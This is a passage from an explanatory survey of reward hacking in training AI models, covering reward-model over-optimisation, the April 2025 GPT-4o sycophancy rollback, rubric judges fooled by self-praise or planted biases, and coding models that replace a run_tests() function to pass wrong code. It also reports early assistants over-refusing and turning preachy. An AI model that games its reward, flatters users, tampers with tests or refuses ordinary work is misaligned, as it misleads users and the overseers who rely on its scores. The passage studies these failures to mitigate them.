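Li and colleagues conclude that agents should learn to treat ethical rules as limits on which strategies are available, rather than as penalties to weigh against the reward. The Jiminy Cricket results support this conclusion as long as immoral actions are identified perfectly. With true labels, nearly banning those actions left about a tenth as much immorality as penalizing them in the reward (0.13 against 1.26). When RoBERTa's labels determined what to ban, most of that advantage disappeared (1.90 against 2.15).

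## Chat assistants trained on human approval

Nobody can label every possible reply from a chat assistant in advance, the way Hendrycks and colleagues labelled the actions in 25 games. Developers instead ask people which of two replies they prefer, and train a reward model to predict those choices. The developers want an assistant that is useful and does no harm. They score it on predicted approval, and have added terms for harmlessness, other qualities and staying close to a trusted model.

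### From comparisons to a score

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an early assistant on human approval. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and they picked the more helpful and honest one. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant.

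A reward model gives each reply a number, r. The usual formula turns the gap between two numbers into the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal numbers mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities match people's choices as well as possible. The developer can then optimise against r through *best-of-n sampling*, where the assistant writes n replies and a program keeps the one with the highest r, or through reinforcement learning, which changes the assistant itself.

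The reward model learns the raters' mistakes and makes some of its own. Bai and colleagues noticed that workers often preferred replies with broken web links, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. The reward model scored a fluent but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know".

To test whether training exploited such errors, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised an assistant against one of the two. The two models gave the assistant similar scores until roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. This check is partial because both halves came from the same workers, so a mistake the workers shared would have distorted both models' scores.

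### The curve that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement of the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. They then optimised an assistant to score well on one of the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

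They measured optimisation pressure by how far the assistant had moved from its starting point. The *KL divergence* compares the probabilities that two models give to the same replies, and it is zero when the models are identical. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n, and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Keeping the best of 16 replies gives a KL divergence of about 1.8, and keeping the best of 1,000 gives about 5.9. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R follows

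best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where R is zero for the assistant before optimisation. Roughly, α is how much optimisation helps at first and β is how quickly the benefit wears off. For example, if α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the best-of-n formula gives a gold score of 0.5 when d is 1, a peak of 0.9 when d is 3, and zero again when d is 6. The small model's score would keep rising, so a developer who watched only that number would see steady progress throughout.

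Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, one of the four ways a proxy fails. If the longer replies in the training data were usually better, the reward model may learn to favour length, and the optimised assistant will keep adding words after they stop being useful. The researchers had seen assistants do this in other experiments.

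A larger assistant did not exploit the reward model more. One with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. But Gao and colleagues tested only those two sizes, and they warn that neither could deliberately manipulate a reward model. An assistant that could do so might not follow the formula.

The experiment also leaves out errors in the labels, because the gold model is right by definition. Human raters can be wrong about what they see. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without grasping it. A reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would still have rewarded this behavior.

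### Later measurements

Some newer methods train the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgements. It also reports that a correction for length, added to reduce over-optimisation, changed the trade-off between quality and distance but did not help and may have made the problem worse.

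Developers can also collect new comparisons on the assistant's latest replies and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance into k rounds should raise the final gold score by βd log k, if α and β stay the same. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tried four rounds with a small assistant. Over-optimisation shrank, and by far the best results came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. The gains mostly tailed off after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained in every variant.

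Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much the number of comparisons matters. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K is larger than about log M, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. More data also helps very slowly. Taken at face value, the formula says that doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, for instance from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

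Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, growth proportional to log M fitted the data almost as well, and would make extra comparisons more valuable. They selected from replies a model had already written, without training an assistant or asking human raters, so the exact law may not hold for a real chat assistant.

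### Harmlessness beside helpfulness

Bai and colleagues added an ethics term to their assistant's score. They asked workers to provoke the model into harmful replies, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and to pick the *more harmful* of two replies. They then reversed those choices to measure harmlessness. The first batch of data contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on both kinds, so the proportion of each kind in the data served as the weight λ.

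The assistant's score clearly had to include harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Reward models trained mainly on one of these qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other. Workers could far more easily provoke harmful responses from an assistant trained only to be helpful than from one trained on both qualities, which was much less harmful and still very helpful.

But an assistant can be harmless without being useful. Bai and colleagues report that early versions of their assistant recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. An assistant only has to recognise a harmful request and say "I can't answer that" to score well on it, which is easier than learning to be helpful.

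The way they collected the data probably made this worse. Because workers always chose the more harmful reply, conversations grew steadily more harmful, and the data contained few examples of excellent replies to bad requests. Bai and colleagues advise other developers to have workers choose the better reply instead. They also found that larger reward models were much less sensitive to the data mixture. This matches the teacher example, in which observers who were harder to fool left the school a wider range of safe weights.

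Later developers changed both the judge and the scoring formula. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, replaced the human harmlessness labels with an AI model's judgments based on written principles, and aimed for an assistant that explains its objections instead of dodging the question. The researchers told workers comparing the resulting models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies.

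OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score instead of adding them. If both scores run from 0 to 1, adding them with equal weights gives 1 point each to a useless but perfectly safe refusal and a perfectly helpful but completely unsafe answer to a dangerous request. Multiplying them gives both replies 0, while a perfectly safe reply that gives 60% of the help earns 0.6. Doing well on one quality therefore can't make up for complete failure on the other. Someone still has to judge both qualities, and a reply that fools the safety judge will score as well as before.

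### Several reward models at once

Developers often add more than one term to the score. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied when each term stops being useful. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two automatic rewards. One compared the wording of each reply with a reference reply. The other checked whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They evaluated the results with an average of separate automatic measures of the quality and variety of the language, without human ratings.

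When Moskovitz and colleagues trained on either reward alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the reward's value at that peak its *proxy point*. If two rewards are correlated, training on one also moves the other, so the best stopping points for the pair may differ from the separate proxy points. They fitted a surface to the evaluation scores across both rewards and found its highest point at a different pair of values. Targeting that joint point also gave better results than targeting the two separate proxy points.

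Their remedy was to let the weights change during training. A reward's weight rises when the reward is below its target and falls when the reward is above it. In the most successful version, the weight can become negative, so that more of that quality lowers the assistant's score. That version beat a fixed weighting they had tuned over ten runs, and it was more stable when they trained for three times as long. A λ that works well for a short training run can therefore be wrong for a longer one.

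The method needs accurate targets, and setting them 10% too high or too low made the results worse. The designer needs at least occasional access to the true measure to find the targets. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes using the method with a single learned reward model, repeating the search several times and keeping the most cautious stopping point.

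An *ensemble* combines several reward models that are all meant to measure the same thing. Averaging their scores cancels some of their errors. Using the lowest score is stricter, because a bad reply scores well only if every model rates it highly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed using ensembles with this kind of cautious scoring. Wolf and colleagues tried both the average and the lowest score across successive rounds, and neither removed over-optimisation completely.

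Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) explain in *Helping or Herding?* that the reward models in an ensemble tend to make similar mistakes, and that taking the average or minimum of their scores cannot remove a mistake they all make. If the raters preferred long replies, for example, every reward model trained on their choices will probably give long replies higher scores. Ensembles whose members were trained separately from the start did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training, but their members still shared some errors.

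### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence between the assistant and the model it started from. This penalty, the most common added term, limits how far training can move the assistant from that model, but it doesn't measure whether the assistant is honest or kind. If the starting model flatters people, the penalty favors continued flattery.

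The penalty may do no more than stop training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, shows how the penalty could fail completely. Suppose the reward model overrates one reply in a trillion by a million points. If the assistant learns to give such a reply once every 1,000 turns, its average score rises by about 1,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.02, roughly a tenth of the divergence from picking the better of two replies. Users gain nothing, because the other 999 replies stay the same.

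Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward model's errors have a long enough tail, an assistant can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the starting model and being no more useful. When the errors have a short tail and are unrelated to the true quality of the reply, optimisation improves the replies if the penalty on distance from the starting model is weak enough. Their tests of existing open reward models gave results consistent with short tails. Long tails are therefore a risk with rewards that developers might use in future, but they are probably not the cause of the falls that Gao and colleagues measured.

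*Correlated Proxies* recommends basing the penalty on a different measure of distance, the *chi-squared divergence*. It gives better protection because it grows much faster when an assistant starts doing something the starting model almost never did. In the example above, its square root is about 1,000, as large as the false gain in reward. The comparison covers both the situations a system gets into and what it does in each.

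This penalty is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r now stands for the correlation between the proxy and the goal in the behaviour of a base policy such as the starting model. The penalty is zero for a perfect proxy and grows as the correlation weakens. It guarantees a lower bound on the change in the true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, improve this guarantee. They consider every possible true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and train the system to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The resulting guarantee is

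true improvement ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

where P is the gain in the proxy, χ² is the chi-squared divergence, and both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. Suppose training raises the proxy by 1 and χ² is 2. If r is 0.8, the true reward must rise by at least 0.2. If r is 0.6, the formula guarantees only that it will not fall by more than 0.2.

The designer therefore needs a trustworthy value for r, which is hard to get without measuring the goal. The guarantee also covers only behaviour that the base policy sometimes shows, because the correlation gives no information about other behaviour. In five test environments, Liu and colleagues' method had better worst-case results than the method from *Correlated Proxies*, as expected since they trained for the worst case. Its average results were also higher and less variable across a wide range of correlations, which is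 more informative.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the signal seemed sensible, but users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them.

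OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial on their own. It believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

If OpenAI is right, part of the score had been restraining flattery under real training pressure, as defenders of added terms would hope. A new term then helped to undo that restraint, even though the old term may have been as accurate as before. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply one point higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering reply two points higher. The flattering reply gets the higher total once the ratings have more than half the weight of the primary signal. A designer who adds a term therefore has to check how it affects the terms that already work.

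OpenAI's account leaves some of this uncertain, because the company did not publish the weights, say what the primary signal was, or report any test of the update without the user ratings. In its first statement, copied to a forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, argued in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that using thumbs-up data at all is risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

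Before launch, OpenAI gave the updated model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between replies and how they used the model. The results were good, but they were a poor check on flattery because they relied partly on the same kind of approval that the update had rewarded. The company's other evaluations also looked good, but none of those required for launch tracked sycophancy.

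Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Their impressions were the nearest thing to a held-out measure, but OpenAI overrode them because users seemed to like the update. It later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI has since said it will include sycophancy tests in its launch process and block launches over qualitative concerns even when the metrics look good. Under that policy, testers' concerns can stop a release without first becoming a term in the score.

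## Written principles and rubrics marked by a model

OpenAI's testers sensed that something was off about the GPT-4o update, but the launch tests had no criterion for it. A developer can try to avoid this by writing down the spirit of the exercise beforehand and having a second model judge whether each reply complies. Written principles can describe conduct that no simple program can measure, and a model can read far more replies than human raters can.

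### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's researchers tried this in 2022 with Constitutional AI. In the first stage, an assistant answered provocative requests, criticised each answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the assistant to give the rewritten answers directly.

The second stage turns the principles into a reward. The assistant writes two replies to the same prompt. A judge model compares them against one principle, drawn at random from a list of 16, and picks the reply that fits it better. If the judge gives reply A a probability of 80%, that number becomes the label for the pair. The researchers then train a reward model on these labels and on human comparisons for helpfulness, and optimise the assistant against it.

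Crowdworkers found the resulting assistants less harmful than ones trained on human harmlessness labels, at a similar level of helpfulness. But the researchers also reported Goodhart's law in overtrained models, which became preachy and harsh with users who asked for something harmful. These models also added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocation. The judge had presumably rated such phrases highly in a few replies where they fitted. The researchers reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, and kept some of the judge's labels closer to 50% so that they would express less certainty.

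Those principles applied to every request. Developers now often use a separate rubric for each prompt, particularly in medicine, science and instruction following, where no program can check the answer. Experts write some of these rubrics, but training needs thousands of them, so models usually write the rest.

### From a checklist to a number

A rubric gives each criterion a weight, which is negative for things a reply should avoid. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used, the reward is

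R = (weights of good things present + weights of bad things avoided) / (sum of all weights)

where every weight counts as a positive number. The result lies between 0 and 1. This is the formula M + λE with many added terms, each with its own λ.

Suppose a parent writes that a baby has a fever. The rubric gives 5 points for saying that a baby under three months needs urgent care, 1 point each for five routine tips such as offering fluids, and 3 points for not recommending aspirin. A reply that gives only the urgent advice earns 8 of the 13 points, or about 0.62, and so does a reply that gives the five tips but never mentions urgent care.

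### A weak judge and a stronger one

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied how much of a rise in rubric score reflects real improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on medical and science questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks did not count towards the reward.

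Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had just begun to mark as met were rejected by all three panel members. The table also shows how often each judge agreed with the panel's majority on answers from the untrained model.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
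| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the late improvement therefore appeared only in that judge's own scores. This happened even though the judge agreed with the panel on more than four in five medical criteria, because training concentrated on the criteria it got wrong.

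Some of these rejected credits may be noise. An inconsistent judge will sometimes mark a criterion as met that it rejected 25 steps earlier, even if the answer is no better. Once answers stop improving, such errors make up a larger share of new credits, even without any exploitation. But the weak judge's total kept rising while the panel's total stayed flat, and noise alone would not cause that.

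HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, gave a similar result. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In about 35%, the judge read something into the answer, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The mistakes look like general difficulties in marking against a checklist rather than quirks of one model.

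### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a bad answer if the rubric omits what is bad about it. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge with those from the original model. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they weren't.

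On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Their overall quality fell by about a point.

The content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to criteria that rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. During training, the share of the first kind that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer, but can hardly list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. This is another example of the problem of unvarying background, since ordinary answers are of tolerable length and nobody thinks to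 ask for that until training produces an answer that is too long.

Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. They did not rewrite the rubrics with more weight on errors and train again, and they had the resources for only one training run per setting.

### Adding criteria up or requiring them together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes much of the problem to adding up the points. In a sum, a reply can make up for missing the one decision that matters by collecting easy points elsewhere, as in the fever example.

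In the experiments, Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, was trained on medical rubrics and then scored on coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, which are similar to those rewarded in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. One of these criteria is that a reply should not bury an emergency referral in a mass of text. A model, rather than a human, judged both.

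| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria added up, answers held to half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, no points unless the whole group is met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten as short descriptions | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
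| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training the model on the sum of the criteria improved coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shorter answers recovered almost none of it, so length was not the main problem.

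The *failure clauses* are the closest thing here to a spirit term. Each is a sentence that voids a whole group of criteria if the reply works against the group's purpose, such as by delaying urgent care. They clearly changed the incentive. When the researchers inserted a needless high-risk test into existing answers, the summed reward rose by 0.3 points, while the reward with failure clauses fell by 5.8. After training, however, the clauses improved appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which is within the usual variation between training runs.

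Even the best of these rewards left the model far below where it started. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining loss to adding points across groups. But another variant put every criterion into a single group, so that none could offset another, and appropriateness was still only 36.9. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that the rubrics omit things, therefore probably accounts for part of the loss.

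Another, simpler remedy was to train the model to imitate example answers from the same collection of rubrics, with no score to raise. Appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage also improved, but the model did worse on tests of medical and scientific knowledge.

Summed rubrics do not always do this much damage. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing tasks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not explain the increase.

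*LongTraceRL* (2026) includes a small, clean test of the same issue. It trained a model to answer questions about long documents, with a reward that combined the answer's correctness with a rubric score for the reasoning. In the normal version, only correct answers could earn the rubric score. When wrong answers could earn it too, the combined reward was higher, but the average on held-out benchmarks fell from 59.0 to 57.1. This change gave the model an incentive to list plausible names from the document instead of working out the answer. The rubric score worked as intended only when the answer had to be correct to earn it.

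### Criteria against hacking

None of these experiments simply told the judge to look out for cheating, but He, Li and colleagues (2025) did in *AdvancedIF*. The researchers, most of whom work at Meta, were training the company's Llama 4 Maverick model to follow complicated instructions. Early in the project, the model began adding remarks such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" to its answers, and the judge sometimes marked the answers as if these remarks were true.

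He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric. The response must be clean, without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and it must be complete, with no last sentence cut off. They report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments.

Their published comparison consists of one prompt. A teacher asks for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class, about half of them mentioning fruit or vegetables. The model trained with the two criteria gives five jokes and stops. The model trained without them follows most of its jokes with a note on which instructions the joke satisfies, then revises one joke, prints the whole set again, and starts over. The first answer is better because the criteria removed the notes and the repetition, but they did not make the model follow the teacher's instruction. All five of its jokes mention fruit or vegetables, instead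 of about half, and they are no funnier than the other model's.

He and colleagues give no figures for how often the trick occurred with and without the criteria. They report that the full method raised the share of prompts on which the model met every requirement from 51.4% to 58.1%. That gain partly reflects a better judge, which they trained on experts' markings. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement with human markers, the trained judge scored 0.73 and the untrained judge 0.52.

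The form of the reward probably helped as well. He and colleagues gave a reply 1 point if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a reply that failed either of the new criteria, for instance by boasting, scored 0 however well it did on the others. In the earlier notation, λ was large enough to work as a ban. When they instead rewarded the fraction of criteria met, the final result was 53.6% rather than 58.1%, though their benchmark also counts only complete success, which favours the stricter reward.

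This result gives limited support to the defenders of added terms. The researchers had already seen the behaviour they were forbidding, and a judge can recognise it by reading the reply. Developers who penalise coding models for tampering with tests are also targeting a known trick. To judge whether a reply respects the spirit of the request, a model would have to recognise tricks that nobody has seen yet, and He and colleagues did not test a criterion of that kind.

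### Planted biases

A judge's weaknesses are hard to study because nobody knows exactly what they are. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted weaknesses of their own. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a reply has some worthless feature. This bonus acts as a spirit term that measures the wrong thing, with a λ that the researchers control.

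They tried four features on two tasks, again with Qwen3-4B as the policy. The table gives the training step at which hacking began and the model's later result on a benchmark for that task. Without a planted bias, training raised the instruction-following result from 31.7 to 33.3 and the health result from 42.8 to 47.4.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instructions: onset | Instructions: result | Health: onset | Health: result |
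|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | 27.3 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Blessings and good wishes | None | – | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| A rigid format | Step 301 | 27.3 | None | – |
| Praise of its own answer | Step 478 | 23.7 | Step 460 | 36.1 |

The model exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. Wang and colleagues suggest that in the other two, the feature was rare in that kind of answer, so the model hardly ever produced it by chance and never learned that it raised the score.

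How soon the model learned to exploit a bias depended on whether the favored feature was more common in good answers or bad ones. Early in training, good wishes were slightly more common in good health answers than in bad ones, so ordinary learning made them more frequent, and the bonus soon became the main reason they increased. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the model took hundreds of steps longer to learn to exploit it. Self-praise also did the most harm on both tasks. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer who checks for hacking early and finds none may have missed the most harmful kind.

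On the health task, models that exploited the planted words or good wishes still did slightly better than the untrained model. A model can therefore learn something useful from a flawed judge even while exploiting it.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find the onset of hacking from the training records, without access to the clean score. It compares early replies with late ones, guesses what has changed, and narrows down when the change began. Its best version located the onset in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that read the replies at each step in isolation missed three of the six. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms. It does suggest that a judge could be used to compare replies across training instead of scoring them. A cheerful blessing at the end of one medical answer looks harmless, and a reader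 would have reason to suspect the score only after seeing that every answer now ends with one.

### Changing the criteria at every step

A fixed rubric gives the policy a fixed target. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion is not rewarded every time. They scored all replies to the same prompt with the same reduced rubric to keep the comparison fair.

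GPT-4o-mini judged answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, checked the results on separate benchmarks. When an eight-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout, its medical score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall for learned reward models.

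Dropping about half of the criteria reduced the fall. Over steps 400 to 600, the stronger judge's score averaged 30.1 instead of 28.2 in medicine and 57.4 instead of 50.4 in science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Results for smaller models were mixed, and for the smallest, dropping half the criteria made no difference in medicine.

Dropout is Manheim's strategy of randomisation, which helped little in the linear teacher example. Yang and colleagues show that dropout also leaves the average direction of training essentially unchanged. It adds noise, which is largest for replies whose advantage comes from a single criterion. They offer this as an intuition for why the method works rather than a proven mechanism.

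Near-duplicate criteria weaken the protection. If a rubric asks for clear language in two separate criteria, and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues report that a variant of the method that drops similar criteria together further improved the stronger judge's scores.

Stopping training at the right moment would have helped more than dropout did. In science, the model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5, ten points above the later score of the model trained with dropout. But a developer needs a measure other than the training score to find that peak. The stronger judge can provide one, since checking a few hundred replies occasionally takes much less work than marking every reply in training.

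Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and then compare how likely the policy is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities are, the more the policy has absorbed the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak judge, the training score kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so it did not show when to stop.

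### How far a stronger judge helps

A better judge narrows the gap. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the decline in overall quality, as judged without a rubric, shrank from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. In the teacher example, the better judge corresponds to observers who see through more of the displays. But quality still declined in both subjects, and even in science the trained model's answers won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original's.

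Perfect marking would not close the rest of the gap, because a perfect marker still awards points only for what is on the list. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes this point about methods such as dropout, which act during training and leave the rubric's defects in place. It proposes repairing rubrics before training, though this can fix only the omissions that someone finds.

It is less clear what happens when the policy is as capable as its judge. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with the weak judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the share of rejected credits rose by about as much as before. At least in that range, size alone did not make the policy better at exploiting the judge. But all of these policies were far weaker than current leading models, and none showed any ability to work out what its judge would miss.

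A developer could also drop the list and ask a strong model which answer is better overall, as the panel did. The score would then reflect qualities the list omitted, but this depends on strong models agreeing about quality. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two strong models, given no rubric, compared answers from before and after training. Both preferred the original model's medical answers, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original model's answers in 90% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in 1%.

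## Coding models penalised for cheating on tests

Code is easier to check than medical advice, because a program can run it against tests. But a model can sometimes pass the tests by tampering with them. A developer who knows about this can penalise it. Such a penalty is close to the best case for the proposal, because the forbidden act is specific and someone can check afterwards whether it happened.

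In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda followed up experiments they had published in December 2025 on penalising coding models for cheating on tests. The first experiments used three training runs of 200 steps for each setting. The follow-up used ten runs, most of them 400 steps long, and its results were less encouraging.

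### Replacing the test function

To get a model that could solve more programming problems, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on medium and hard exercises from the programming website LeetCode. An answer earned 3 points for passing all the tests and 0.5 for being properly formed code, so a working solution earned 3.5.

The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the answer. If the model's code defined its own run_tests(), the training program ran that function instead of the real tests. The model could therefore earn 3.5 points for a wrong solution by writing a test that always passes, though nobody told it this. The researchers counted an answer as cheating if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones, which served as the held-out measure.

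Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. In the first experiments, it found the loophole within about 100 training steps in every run, and by the end it cheated in about 79% of evaluation cases. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but replaced the tests anyway. When the researchers closed the loophole and trained the model again, it almost never cheated.

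### Subtracting points or discarding answers

Wong and colleagues then added a detector to flag suspected cheating and used it in two ways. The first was a penalty of 3 points for each flagged answer (λ = 3 in the earlier notation), equal to the reward for passing the tests. The second was *screening*, which discards flagged answers so that they don't influence training.

The table shows how well the penalty worked in the first experiments. The *probe* is a small classifier that looks for signs of cheating in the model's internal activity. The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given a written description of common tricks.

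| Detector | Accuracy during training | Result with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 100% | About 0% cheating |
| Perfect labels with 10% flipped at random | 90% | 15% cheating on average, with one run of three taken over by it |
| Probe | About 80% | 0% cheating |
| Language-model judge | About 50% | Protection against cheating, but weaker coding |

After training with perfect labels, the model solved slightly more problems than after training without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. The probe's penalty nearly eliminated cheating, with at most three cheats among the roughly 51,000 answers in each run. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a conference paper on this work, concludes that the best methods match training without a loophole, but warns about imperfect detection and differences between runs.

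Screening prevented cheating less reliably than the penalty did. In the first experiments, cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. Screening withholds the reward for a cheat but doesn't penalise it. But it reduced coding skill by about 2 percentage points less than the penalty did at the same detector accuracy, because honest answers that the detector wrongly flagged were discarded rather than penalised.

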